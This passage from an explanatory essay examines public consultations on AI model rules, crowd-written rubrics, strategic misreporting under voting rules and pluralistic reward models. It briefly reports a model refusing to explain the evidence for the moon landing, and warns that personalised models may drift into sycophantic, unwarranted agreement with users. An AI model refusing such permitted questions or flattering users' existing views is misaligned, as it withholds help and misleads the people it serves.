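The public's model also explained the evidence that the moon landing was real, whereas the other model refused to answer. But the public's model declined more questions about political opinions, so its answers matched those of every political group slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. This doesn't necessarily mean it failed to follow the public's rules, since people can hold strong political views and still want an assistant to stay out of politics.

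Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle. The lower bias might therefore come from the principles about objectivity, from the one about disability, or from incidental differences between the two training runs.

### OpenAI's rankings and staff review

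In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted much broader public input. Its next exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), was about the same size but more international. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. Everyone had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language.

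OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 invented prompts on which reasonable people might disagree about the best answer. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt and gave their reasons. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. To find out what the Spec implied, it gave the text to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same responses.

The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience. The overall figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already trained the model on data related to human preferences, so the model may have agreed with the participants for reasons unrelated to the Spec. OpenAI could test this by having the model rank the responses without the Spec.

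OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model suggested edits and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted edits, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported those edits. The automated method missed that people would want the assistant to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher noticed it.

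The first method favours majorities. Suppose 60 per cent of participants prefer y to y′ and the Spec implies the opposite. Reversing the Spec's position raises agreement with the Spec from 40 to 60 per cent, however strongly the minority objects. OpenAI said it had focused on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreements among participants for later research.

Staff then reviewed the proposals. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the announcement, one change clarified that the assistant may write political content for a broad audience on any topic, politician or party. The October edition of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) contains this rule. The summary also reports that many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people and a large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI adopted neither proposal at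 that stage, and the October edition still restricted both.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling the participants on political content. The participants had judged single conversations, and someone who finds one tailored letter harmless may not have considered the effect of a campaign sending a million of them. But OpenAI didn't present that argument to the participants and ask again, or check the final wording with them. Their role was to advise OpenAI, which made the decision itself. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) confirms that staff from across the company approve the final text.

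Anthropic compared two trained models, but OpenAI's announcement reports no such comparison, so the exercise's effect on model behaviour is unknown. OpenAI has kept revising the Model Spec since, and in October 2026 it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values.

### Crowd-written rubrics in 2026

OpenAI's researchers later re-examined the same participants' answers to find out why they preferred one response to another. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues explain in *CoVal* (2026) that each participant had also rated six criteria for a good response to each prompt, from −10 for "avoid this" to 10 for "do this", and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

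These criteria often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another was that it should include relevant Islamic context. The researchers therefore released both the full set and a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. They acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

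In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 4, its weight is 8. If only the participant who wrote a criterion saw it, and rated it 10, its weight is 10. If half of the raters give a criterion 10 and the other half give it −10, its weight is zero, the same as if all of them were indifferent.

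To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Participants preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons. The researchers also combined the participants' rankings by averaging each response's position, which is Borda's rule. The scores matched this combined order on about 75 per cent of pairs.

### Open choices and defaults

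Huang and colleagues were unusually open about their choices, publishing a flowchart of their decisions, the anonymised votes and the code. They explained why they used group-aware consensus and named alternatives, such as keeping every statement and weighting it by its support.

Anthropic also took the number of ideas from its existing constitution, so the public could change the contents but not the length. It used Polis's usual method to set the number of opinion groups, although this number affects how strict the formula is. A statement that 90 per cent of every group supports scores 0.81 with two groups but only 0.66 with four, which is below the cut-off. Participants voted on each principle separately, and the researchers left the trade-offs between principles to the model.

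OpenAI said that its staff would make the final decision and that it had selected the prompts in advance. Its choice of GPT-5 Thinking to interpret the Spec was a less visible influence, since another model might have found disagreements elsewhere. Neither company asked its participants which rule should combine their answers.

The choice of participants also limits what the results can justify. Rules that Americans approve may not suit people elsewhere, and about 1,000 people across 19 countries are too few to represent most of those countries separately. Kirk and colleagues' simulation with the PRISM data, described earlier, showed that an unrepresentative panel can leave other groups less satisfied even when average satisfaction barely changes.

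### Gains from misreporting

Participants in a consultation have more reason to answer strategically than contractors who annotate responses for a wage, who usually have little stake in the result. This is especially true if participants read in the instructions, as they did in Anthropic's experiment, that their answers will shape an AI system.

Suppose three people rank four responses under Borda's rule, which gives three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for fourth. Two of them rank the responses B, A, C, D. The third, Maya, prefers A, B, C, D. If she ranks them honestly, B wins with 8 points to A's 7. If she instead claims to prefer A, C, D, B, A still has 7 points but B falls to 6, so A wins. Maya had already ranked A first, so she helped it win by exaggerating her dislike of its main rival.

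A Bradley–Terry fit is open to the same tactic because it ranks responses in Borda's order. Exaggeration is even easier with ratings, because a participant who would honestly rate a criterion 4 out of 10 can raise its average by entering 10.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that a rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings, accepts every combination of rankings and allows at least three options to win can be strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship. In a dictatorship, the same person always gets their favourite among the options that can win. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't imply that people will lie, or that they will know enough about others' answers to lie successfully.

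There are several ways around the theorem, but each has a drawback. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, because a false answer can only help the option the voter likes less. Wojtowicz and colleagues extend this to a model that faces many separate choices between two responses. If people vote on each choice separately, and the votes count only which response they prefer and not how strongly, nobody gains by exaggerating. The drawback is that a slight majority can overrule a minority that cares far more.

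A second way is to pick one person at random and follow that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, because a lie matters only if the liar is picked, and then it can only hurt them. But this method can miss a good compromise. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite response, which gives them a utility of 1 and the others 0, while an eleventh response gives everyone 0.9. Following a random person gives each of them 0.1 on average, a ninth of what the eleventh response would give, and the loss grows with more people.

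Kleine Buening and colleagues propose Median-of-MLEs, a method for reward models trained on noisy comparisons that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe as approximately strategyproof. It takes a median of separate estimates of people's preferences instead of pooling all the comparisons. Suppose five annotators give brevity weights of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so that the average is 2. If the last annotator pretends that her weight is 14, the average rises to 4, which is what she wanted. The median stays at 2, and she could change it only by understating how much she cares about brevity, which would lower it.

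The median also doesn't reflect how much people care. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grants raises average utility but makes most students slightly worse off, so a developer who follows the median would omit them.

Approximate guarantees need testing too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes how developers of learned auction rules estimate what a bidder could gain by lying, which they do by searching for profitable lies. A weak search makes the rule look safer than it is.

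### One model or several

Both consultations produced a single set of rules for everyone. Yet Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied representative samples from five countries, with 15,000 participants in total, and found that people's preferences vary substantially (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*).

Training can hide such variation even when the reward model has captured it accurately. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, and a language model starts out producing both equally often. The fitted score gap is 0.41. Training with τ = 1 makes the model produce A 60 per cent of the time, matching people's preferences. With τ = 0.1, it produces A 98 per cent of the time. Researchers use the term "preference collapse" when a minority's preference nearly disappears in this way. Setting τ to 1 doesn't reliably prevent it, because the result also depends on the starting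 model. If that model already produced A 90 per cent of the time, training with τ = 1 would raise the figure to 93 per cent.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes using several reward models instead of one. A set of reward models is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the share of models that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it.

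In the earlier example with five annotators, a single Bradley–Terry model wrongly predicted that most of them prefer B to A. Two reward models, one for each of the annotators' two rankings, reproduce all three win rates exactly when weighted 60 and 40 per cent. Three equally weighted models can reproduce a Condorcet cycle, which no single score can. Distributional preference learning also represents disagreement, but it gives each response a separate spread of scores, so it doesn't show which responses appeal to the same people.

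A small set of reward models can be roughly calibrated. If a developer could fit a reward model perfectly to any one person, the win rate among the models of 25 randomly chosen people would typically be within 10 percentage points of the population's, and with 100 people it would be within about 5. But fitting a model to each person requires many judgments from each, so a practical method has to learn the set from pooled data.

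But different groups of rankings can produce the same win rates, as an earlier example showed. A perfectly calibrated set of reward models can therefore include one whose top-ranked option is nobody's favourite. Records of who made each choice would reveal the mistake.

A developer can use a calibrated set in different ways:

- pick a reward model at random for each conversation and answer with a language model trained on it
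- show the user answers from several such language models
- let each user choose one, or infer which one suits them
- flag prompts on which the reward models disagree, so that people can examine them.

Random choice keeps the minority's share of answers, but a user may get an answer meant for someone else. If the developer instead treats the reward models' outputs as votes and always gives the winning response, the minority's preference is lost again.

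Matching users to models would satisfy more people, and OpenAI has suggested that future work could define several sets of defaults for different perspectives and value systems. But a personalised model may learn from users' approval to tell them more of what they already think. This is plausible because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that even a short user profile increased unwarranted agreement. For example, if one person in ten prefers to hear that the moon landing was faked, a calibrated set of ten reward models would include one that rewards that claim.

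A single model has the opposite danger, because its mistakes and leanings affect everyone who uses it. Much depends on what a developer lets users change. OpenAI explained in 2026 that its assistant can adapt its tone and style to what a user seems to want, but should depart from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed. Users can't override the hard safety rules. A user can still ask for one-sided arguments, but the assistant shouldn't start giving them just because the user has rewarded them in the past.
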